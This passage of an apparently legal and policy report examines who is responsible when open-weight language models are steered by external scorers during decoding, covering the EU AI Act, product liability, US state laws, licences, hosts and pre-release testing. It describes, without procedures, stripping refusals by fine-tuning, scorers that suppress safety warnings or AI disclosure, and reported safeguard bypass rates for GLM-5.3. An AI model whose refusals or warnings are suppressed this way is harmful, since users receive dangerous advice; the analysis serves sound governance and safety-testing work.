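A business can also become the provider of a model that it hasn't modified. Suppose a non-EU developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its distribution and use in the EU. A software firm then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. Under the guidelines, the software firm is the provider of the model, because the developer never agreed to put it on the EU market.

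A developer's decision to exclude Europe could matter more to a small firm than the one-third rule. A firm that overlooked the exclusion might take on all the duties of a model provider, whether or not it used guidance. Without the exclusion, the developer would normally remain the provider when someone else brought the model into the EU.

### High-risk systems and Article 25

The rules for high-risk systems don't depend on compute or on whether the weights have changed. A system is high-risk if its purpose falls within certain sensitive areas, including hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, or if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer or other outside party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

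- It puts its own name on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification to the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A hardware shop's AI assistant that sells drills and heaters isn't high-risk, so Article 25 doesn't apply however strongly the shop steers it during decoding. According to the Commission's Service Desk, changes to an AI system have no legal implications in principle, but developers of high-risk systems have to plan for changes.

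A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment. That assessment checks whether the system meets the high-risk requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The change must also affect whether the system meets those requirements, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page mentions a new operating system or software architecture, neither of which involves retraining, as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

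Suppose the hardware shop buys a tool that uses an open-weight model to rank job applicants. The shop attaches a scorer trained on past personnel records to favour applicants who resemble long-serving staff. The model's weights stay the same, but the tool may become less accurate for applicants whose backgrounds differ from those of existing staff. If the vendor's assessment didn't allow for such a scorer, the shop has probably made a substantial modification. It would then become the provider of the modified tool and need a new conformity assessment.

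Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses a similar case in which a retailer's personnel department changes how much a hiring tool counts each criterion and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist. The department uses settings that the vendor provided and adds no code or training data. Schnurr notes that the tool's risks may still change, and treats it as an open question whether adjusting the settings this way is a substantial change.

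The answer depends partly on the vendor's original assessment. If the vendor had tested its own scorer at guidance strengths from 0 to 2, a retailer that chose 1 would remain within the plan, but one that chose 10 or connected a different scorer probably wouldn't. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice, because a broad initial assessment takes more work but lets customers make more changes without a new assessment.

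Schnurr proposes that future official guidelines sort changes into four groups:

| Where the change occurs | Examples |
|---|---|
| The model | Fine-tuning, distillation, removing knowledge |
| The wider system | New tools or data sources, revised system prompts |
| Safeguards | Different filters, guardrails or safety thresholds |
| Organisation | Different arrangements for human oversight or monitoring |

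A scorer that favours certain job applicants fits best in the second group, and one that suppresses refusals fits in the third. Under the typology, a change can matter legally even when the weights stay the same, but the typology is only a proposal from CERRE, a think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input. The Commission has been preparing its own guidelines on substantial modification.

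Schnurr also gives the example of a hospital that uses several AI systems in sequence, one of which estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its vendor updates it as planned, and it becomes more accurate. But later systems rely on its scores, and they may perform worse because their developers tested them on the old ones. A scoring firm could cause the same problem by updating a reward model that already guides somebody else's hiring tool. None of the hospital's systems necessarily undergoes a substantial modification by itself, so it isn't clear who must check the combination.

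### When guidance changes a system's purpose

A general-purpose assistant can become a high-risk system solely because of how a company uses it. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company gives a general assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose to recruitment.

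Guidance might also contribute to such a change. Suppose the shop's manager asks a general assistant to summarise CVs but ranks the applicants personally. Mayer Brown reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, pointing a person to relevant information can count as preparatory work and fall outside the high-risk rules, but making a specific recommendation or evaluation can't. If the shop then adds a scorer that favours glowing descriptions of applicants with retail experience, the summaries become more like recommendations.

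It would be hard to decide at what guidance strength the purpose had changed. Schnurr observes that general-purpose systems usually have no original conformity assessment to use as a baseline.

If the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the previous provider is no longer considered its provider. It must still supply documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give the shop reasonable technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

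Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help they will give its provider. This would cover a firm that sold the shop a scorer for its hiring tool. People who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the author of a free scorer would not normally need such an agreement. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so on paper the developer of the open-weight model would need an agreement with the shop. It is hard to see how a developer could make one with everyone who downloads its weights.

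### When the rules apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, postponed the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's high-risk chapter, which include Article 25, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

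| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, and the new bans on sexual imagery | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of older general-purpose models' providers | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
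| High-risk safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

"Older" models are those on the market before 2 August 2025. Similarly, Mayer Brown explains that the rules for high-risk systems will cover a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A retailer that attached a new scorer to an old hiring tool in 2028 could therefore bring the tool under the rules for the first time.

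### Banned uses and disclosure

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of AI, including harmful manipulation. A scorer that hid a dangerous defect to increase sales might count as harmful manipulation in an extreme case. The new bans concern systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They apply to deployers who use a system for this purpose and to companies that put one on the market without reasonable safety measures. A deployer who used guidance to obtain such images would break the law even with an unmodified model.

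Article 50 requires providers of chatbots to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Guidance could stop a model from disclosing that it is an AI, even if it was trained to do so. The shop can solve this by putting a permanent notice in the chat window, which no scorer can affect.

The Act doesn't cover systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Articles 5 or 50. It also places no deployer duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who attaches a hostile scorer to a model for personal use may therefore have no duties under the Act, though other laws still apply.

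### What the developer remains responsible for

If neither the shop nor the scoring firm becomes the model's provider, the developer remains the provider. For a model with systemic risk, the developer has continuing duties to evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice contains more detailed testing commitments for these developers.

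These duties continue throughout the model's life, which the Commission interprets as including its use after release. The developer must therefore consider risks from how other people use the model. The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of this before release, while it still controls the weights.

It can be hard to tell whether harm counts as a reportable incident. Suppose the heater customer goes to hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning, and the shop's model is one with systemic risk. Serious harm to health is a serious incident if a malfunction of the model directly or indirectly led to it. The developer could argue that the model worked properly and the shop's scorer caused the harm, but the customer could reply that the model still wrote the dangerous advice. Either way, the developer may never hear about the incident unless the shop or a journalist gets in touch.

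Developers of open-weight models sometimes qualify for a partial exemption. A qualifying developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or separate documentation for companies that build on its model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

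To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires very large companies to obtain a separate licence, or if users must pay for access.

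The Commission accepts proportionate licence terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer could probably forbid using guidance to get help with weapons and still qualify for the open-source exemption. A ban on attaching any scorer would be harder to reconcile with the freedom to use and modify the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

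The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The Commission can now demand information from model providers, evaluate their models and require them to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems with its provider. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern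 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents at both companies. Uuk also summarises an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. The signatories worry that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own statements, and want the EU to be able to check them. None of the inquiries that Uuk describes concerns guidance, so they show little about how the Commission would treat it.

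The Commission's questions about hostile guidance are most useful before an open-weight model is released, because a recall order couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

Enforcement could also be difficult when more than one company is involved. The Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers. Its AI Office also has a role in supervising systems built on those models when the same company provides both. National authorities are more likely to supervise a shop that uses another company's model. Until investigators know whether the weights or the scorer caused a problem, it may be unclear which authority should handle the case.

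## Liability, American statutes, licences and the role of hosts

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't compensate the customer with the conservatory, who would have to rely on liability law. In the EU, the customer's best claim is usually against the shop, even though the shop didn't change the model's weights. In the United States, most claims depend on whether somebody was careless, and the new state laws on AI cover catastrophes rather than single injuries. The law is unsettled for many cases in both places, and the *International AI Safety Report* finds it unclear who is accountable for a modified open-weight model.

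### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took care. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still covers older products. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, so the old rules may apply to Ergo and the new rules may apply to an assistant that a shop builds on it next year.

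The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. A claimant has to prove that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that this caused damage. Damage includes injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A customer with carbon monoxide poisoning could therefore claim, but someone who bought an unsatisfactory drill or was unfairly rejected by a hiring tool would need a different law.

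The shop might reply that it supplied only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that printing harmful health advice about horseradish didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The customer could answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice, and that the new directive covers harm software causes when it runs. The customer's argument seems stronger for an assistant that people consult about safety, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

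### Who counts as the manufacturer

The shop counts as the manufacturer because it had the assistant built and runs it under its own name. It is also liable for defective components that it integrated, including the language model and the scorer. The firm that made the scorer can be liable too, if the scorer was defective and made the assistant defective. But a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from its customer's instructions. If the shop ordered a scorer that rewards sales and supplied the old chats to train it, the firm has a good defence. It would have a weaker one if it had advertised the scorer as a safe way to make any chatbot friendlier.

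The directive also has a rule for people who alter somebody else's product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee.
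- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

Neither condition depends on compute, unlike the AI Act's one-third rule, so adding guidance to a finished chatbot could qualify as a substantial modification. A court would probably take "foreseen" in the first condition to mean that the vendor had allowed for the change, because a literal reading would leave careful vendors worse off than careless ones. Under that literal reading, a vendor that lists hostile guidance in its risk assessment has foreseen it, so someone who later attaches a hostile scorer has not substantially modified the product.

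### When the developer is still liable

A model that, as published, nearly always warns about carbon monoxide is hard to call defective. The developer can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. It loses this defence if the later change was within its control, which includes authorising or consenting to modifications. Permissive licences expressly allow modification, so a claimant could argue that the developer consented to the shop's scorer. According to the directive's preamble, however, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component merely by making the connection technically possible or by not forbidding it. A court would probably distinguish a general permission to modify from approval of a particular scorer.

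The claimant might instead argue that the model was defective from the start because it was so easy to steer. Courts must consider the model's reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it. Under the preamble, foreseeable use includes "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A shop that turns up a sales scorer fits this description much better than a criminal who suppresses refusals. If a court did find the model defective, the developer couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the shop. It also couldn't plausibly argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, because researchers have published guidance methods since 2019.

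The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university posts a model on a public repository and the shop builds an assistant on it, the shop can be liable for the model's defects but the university can't. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service would have trouble claiming the exclusion, however, because a free product can still be part of a business.

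It is also uncertain whether open-weight models count as open-source software here. The preamble describes software with openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. Many open-weight releases do not meet this description.

### Evidence and payment

No one can tell from the replies alone whether the weights or the scorer suppressed a warning, so the directive's rules on evidence are important for guidance. Once the customer has made a plausible case, a court can order the shop to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the shop must compile for the purpose. If the shop refuses to disclose its scorer and settings, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, the customer only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The shop can contest these presumptions and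 ask the court to keep its trade secrets confidential.

When several parties are liable, the customer can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards €100,000 against the shop and the scoring firm. If the shop has gone bankrupt, the firm pays everything. If both are solvent, whichever one pays can try to recover a share from the other after the customer has been paid. A court may reduce the compensation if the customer was negligent, for example by ignoring a clear label on the heater.

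### Negligence and foreseeable misuse in America

American liability law comes mainly from the states. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cites the state's general rule, which holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A famous formula from a 1947 case about a barge expresses the idea of reasonable care:

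$$B < P\,L$$

A defendant is careless to skip a precaution if its burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$. Suppose the shop could spend $1,000 to test the scorer on a few hundred safety questions, which would cut the yearly chance of a serious injury from one in 500 to one in 5,000. If an injury would cost $2 million, the expected saving is $3,600 a year, so the shop should have run the test. Juries rarely do this calculation, but lawyers argue in similar terms.

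The same reasoning is less conclusive for the developer. Withholding an open-weight model is a very large burden, because it also deprives everyone who would have used the model well. Smaller precautions, such as filtering the training data, can be inexpensive. A claimant would therefore do better to argue that the developer skipped an inexpensive precaution than that it should never have published the weights.

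A developer can't avoid liability just because somebody else committed the last harmful act. If the risk of such an act is what made the developer's conduct careless, a court can hold both responsible. Deliberate crimes break the chain of causation more often than accidents do, though not always. Developers know that people disable safeguards, so it is easy to show that misuse was foreseeable in general. Causation may be harder to show. If the criminal could have used an equally capable model from another company, the developer can make a marginal-risk argument that the harm would have happened anyway.

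Product liability could also apply, if American courts accept that AI software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot a teenager had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its messages. A claim about a scorer would probably also concern design.

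### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 1047 would have dealt with guidance most directly. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the legislature passed the bill in 2024 but the governor vetoed it. The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for both altered and unaltered copies of very large models. The definition, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), includes a copy "subjected to post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning" and a copy "combined with other software". The bill also listed the removal of safeguards as a post-training modification. A model with a hostile scorer attached would fit these terms.

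The definition was narrower for fine-tuning. It covered copies fine-tuned with up to $3\times10^{25}$ operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded the cheap fine-tuning that people use to disable safeguards, unless they also combined the copy with other software. This was probably a drafting mistake, but it meant that the bill covered guidance more clearly than ordinary fine-tuning.

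Attaching a scorer to a model would not have made anyone a "developer" under SB 1047. The original developer would have kept the duties, including taking reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm and describing how its tests addressed later modifications. It could not have released a model if the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. However, the requirement to be able to shut down a model would have covered only copies the developer controlled, and harm from combining the model with other software would not have counted unless the model had materially contributed to it.

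The two laws that states went on to adopt are less demanding:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York |
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million in training, plus some fine-tuned versions | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $10^{26}$ operations |
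| Altered copies | Named in the definition | No separate category | No separate category |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain causes, or similar | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | Usually 72 hours |

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts compute from later modifications only if the developer made them. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or combination with other software. Large developers must publish a framework for managing foreseeable catastrophic risks. A developer that expects hostile guidance during decoding should arguably address it there, though the law doesn't prescribe a test for it.

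The reporting rules in SB 53 also fit guidance poorly. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. A scorer doesn't modify the weights, and an open licence normally authorises modification anyway. Harm from a guided model would have to qualify as another kind of incident, such as a catastrophe that killed more than 50 people.

New York lawmakers moved in the same direction. An earlier version of their bill on the New York State Senate's website required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model, or combine it with other software, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The rewritten version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits that requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier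 AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law. The act also lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor accepted that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may explain the limits of what it knows.

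Only California's attorney general can seek penalties from developers under SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act gives injured people no new right to sue. Both laws leave existing legal rights in place, so the heater customer could still bring a negligence claim in either state.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal statute yet settles who is responsible for an altered open-weight model, although members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most relevant proposal was still an unpublished draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Senate negotiators want developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could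 challenge its decisions in federal court.

A power to block releases would matter most for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release. But the draft would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with such models. The draft might not cover an open-weight model some months behind the frontier.

The draft would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to do so for three years. By contrast, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers. If Congress overrides state law, the wording will determine whether people can still bring ordinary negligence claims.

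### What licences can do

A licence sets out what people may do with published weights. Permissive licences allow almost anything, including modification and sale. DeepSeek used the MIT licence for R1, and OpenAI used Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss. Use-restricted licences, such as the OpenRAIL family and Meta's licences for Llama, also allow modification but forbid certain uses. These licences usually require anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the restrictions.

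Licence clauses about modified versions probably don't cover guidance. Apache 2.0, for instance, excludes from "derivative works" anything that remains separable from the original or merely links to its interfaces. A scorer that sits in its own file and adjusts the model's probabilities looks separable. A developer that required users to label or disclose every "modified model" might therefore learn nothing about guided models.

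Restrictions on use don't have this gap, because they apply however the user gets the result. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids people to circumvent safety measures intentionally, which would cover a hostile scorer. It also requires them to tell users about known dangers of their AI system. The hardware shop might break that second rule if it knew its scorer suppressed warnings.

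Developers seem to enforce their licences rarely. No reported court ruling appears to have gone against anyone for removing a language model's safeguards in breach of its licence, although thousands of models with their safeguards removed are available to download. A developer first has to find out about the breach, and guidance applied on a private server leaves no evidence that the developer can see. It may then have trouble proving its rights. Copyright protects human creative work, and it isn't settled whether weights produced by an automated calculation qualify. A contract binds only people who accepted it, which may not include someone who got a copy from a third party.

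Licence terms are still useful against companies that care about their reputation, and they give a host a clear reason to remove a file. They are much less useful for getting compensation, because an injured customer usually can't sue over a breach of somebody else's licence. Permissive licences also disclaim liability for the software, but under the EU directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

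### What hosts can see and control

A repository such as Hugging Face can require people to identify themselves before downloading a model, attach warnings, or take the model down. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from a message board known for abuse. But thousands of models without safeguards remain online, so repositories apparently don't consider the removal of refusals enough reason to ban a model.

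Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library can load a new decoding method from a repository, but the user first has to agree to run outside code. This protects the user's computer against malicious software but doesn't test how the method affects a model's refusals or warnings. The repository's host couldn't easily tell from the files alone, because a scoring model that penalises safety warnings looks like any other small model. Someone would have to attach it to a language model and compare the replies with and without it.

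Takedowns may still help, because most people don't build these tools themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Their framework also assigns hosting platforms some of the safety measures for models whose risks are tolerable only with precautions.

A company that runs models for customers handles the prompts and replies, so it can use many of the same safeguards as the developer of a closed model. Some of these hosts let customers add a fixed bonus or penalty to chosen tokens, a crude form of guidance. Customers who want to run a custom scorer will often need a dedicated machine, and a host that only rents out machines may see none of the text. Closer monitoring would also remove one of the main attractions of open weights for hospitals and law firms.

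Hosts' legal duties vary with the service they provide. Under the EU directive, a commercial distributor is liable if an injured person asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier and it can't do so within a month. A free repository may not count as a distributor. A host that sells access to a running model is closer to a manufacturer or a component supplier. American law generally protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content, but it is uncertain whether this covers a model file, and even less certain that it covers text generated on the host's own machines.

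### Who should be responsible

The case for holding developers responsible rests on their control over release, since one decision by a developer affects every later copy. Developers also know their models best and can often afford to pay. They can release a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first gave the model to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

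But a developer can't inspect every scorer people might attach, and it earns nothing from most downloads. If it had to pay for every resulting injury, it would probably stop publishing weights, and careful users would lose the model along with careless ones. The shop would also have less reason to test its own assistant.

The deployer chose the guidance, profits from it and can switch it off. It knows what its customers will ask about, such as patio heaters, so it can test for the relevant dangers far more cheaply than the developer can. It can also buy insurance in proportion to its sales. But a small shop may not understand what it has bought, or have enough money to compensate someone who is seriously hurt.

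Holding hosts responsible makes most sense where they can see the harm and stop it. A host that keeps running an assistant after repeated reports of dangerous advice has little excuse. But if hosts were liable for everything their customers did, they would probably remove useful models as a precaution and read conversations that ought to be private. People could also avoid hosts by running the model at home.

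Shared liability is the most sensible rule, provided each party is liable for what it controlled. The deployer should normally pay first for ordinary injuries. The developer should be liable if it skipped a reasonable precaution before release, and the host if it ignored a danger it knew about. The EU directive is fairly close to this rule for injuries from commercial products, although liability under it doesn't depend on fault. The main drawback is cost, because the parties may spend years arguing over their shares after the customer has been paid.

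### Three difficult cases

If a company attaches a hostile scorer to an open-weight model and sells the package as an assistant that never refuses, and a buyer is hurt by following the assistant's instructions, the company is the obvious defendant. In the EU it would be liable as a manufacturer, and in the United States the buyer could argue that it deliberately removed a precaution. A host that knew about the package and kept selling access might also be liable. The model's developer should be liable only if it had neglected a reasonable safeguard that would have prevented the injury. If a volunteer had given away only the scorer, the EU directive might not apply, and the injured person would have to rely on national negligence law.

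The case of the careless hardware shop is easier. The shop didn't intend to suppress the carbon monoxide warning, but the EU directive doesn't require intent or even carelessness. In an American court, the shop's failure to run a cheap test would be strong evidence of negligence. The shop could then try to recover some of the damages from the scoring firm. Making the developer pay would do little for safety here, because the model gave the warning until the shop added its scorer.

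The hardest case is an anonymous person who runs a guided model at home to defraud pensioners. The fraudster is clearly responsible, but the victims may never identify them, and no host saw the conversations. The EU directive doesn't help, because the fraudster didn't supply a product commercially and the victims lost only money. The developer is the only party the victims can identify. Suing it would be fair if the model added substantially to what the fraudster could already do and a reasonable precaution would have prevented the fraud. Neither condition is likely to be met when the model was used to write persuasive emails.

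If the anonymous user had caused physical injuries instead, the victims might still have nobody to hold liable. The directive allows EU countries to compensate such victims through existing or new schemes, preferably without public money. A country could, for example, ask AI companies to pay into a fund. This would help victims without requiring a court to blame a developer for a scorer it had never seen, but a flat contribution would give developers little reason to take more care before release.

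## Whether release tests should assume hostile guidance

A developer's liability for an altered model may depend on whether it skipped a reasonable precaution before release, and testing is an obvious one. Worst-case evaluation tests what a capable adversary could get from a model, as well as how the model behaves as released. So far, these tests have focused on hostile fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is usually the best way to find out how dangerous a model's abilities are, because guidance rarely adds ability. But fine-tuning alone can't show how well refusals and warnings will last, because a safeguard may withstand retraining and still fail when someone attaches a scorer to guide decoding.

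### What OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models often reported how many dangerous requests the model refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that these figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they made hostile versions of it. One no longer refused requests, and they trained others further to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

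They compared the results with those of three open-weight models and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

The refusals were easy to remove, and the refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. The biology version was far worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1.

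Hacking ability barely changed, and any improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. No model, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

Wallace and colleagues also tried methods that change only how the model runs. In one, the model proposed several next steps in a hacking task and chose one itself. In another, they ran several copies of the model on a biology question and used the most common answer. The voting didn't help, and none of the additional hacking methods improved scores by more than four percentage points. These were weak forms of guidance because no separate scorer chose between the candidates. Wallace and colleagues list best-of-n with a judge model among the methods that might have produced higher scores.

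OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the hostile versions were below the High level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the hostile version while unmodified. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues consider the added risk small but warn that their results are noisy. They didn't make hostile versions of the rival models, so they probably overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added.

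The model card also states the general principle that developers should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Its only example is fine-tuning, but the principle would also cover hostile guidance if the developer considers it part of the reasonable range.

### Release practice in 2026

In a paper published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues said they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai presented the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would spend two weeks testing and strengthening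 its controls. It gave selected security partners access first and published the weights on 28 August.

A staged release like this lets a developer change its plans partway through. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying weights. It also lists three protections Z.ai had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Of these, only the refusal training stays with a downloaded copy of the model.

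How much partners can learn during a staged release depends on the access the developer gives them. Partners who can use the model only through a hosted service can measure its hacking ability and its refusals, but they can't fine-tune it unless the service allows that. To test hostile guidance properly, at least some partners need the weights or the ability to adjust token probabilities.

*GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's model card, reports hacking scores but no tests of altered versions. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on a software flaw, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, so the whole improvement came from further training.

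Outsiders published more worrying results after the weights were released. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but even if their tests were somewhat unfavourable to the model, 64% is high enough to be a concern. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published its own assessment on 17 September. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

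Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release, which could be better protection than refusal training, but only if the ability is gone. If the training only made the model less likely to show it, fine-tuning could bring it back, and guidance might recover some of it too. The released model would score poorly on a hacking test in either case, so a developer that relies on this precaution also needs to test altered versions.

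### What the frameworks ask for

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai published the most detailed framework for these decisions. They argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it rather than by how it behaves as released. They also recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose developers can monitor users and cut off access.

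Their framework sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for versions that people might make from it, including versions without refusals. The developer can publish a green-zone model in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. Because the green zone requires acceptable risk from modified versions too, a developer that tests only the published version can't show that its model belongs there.

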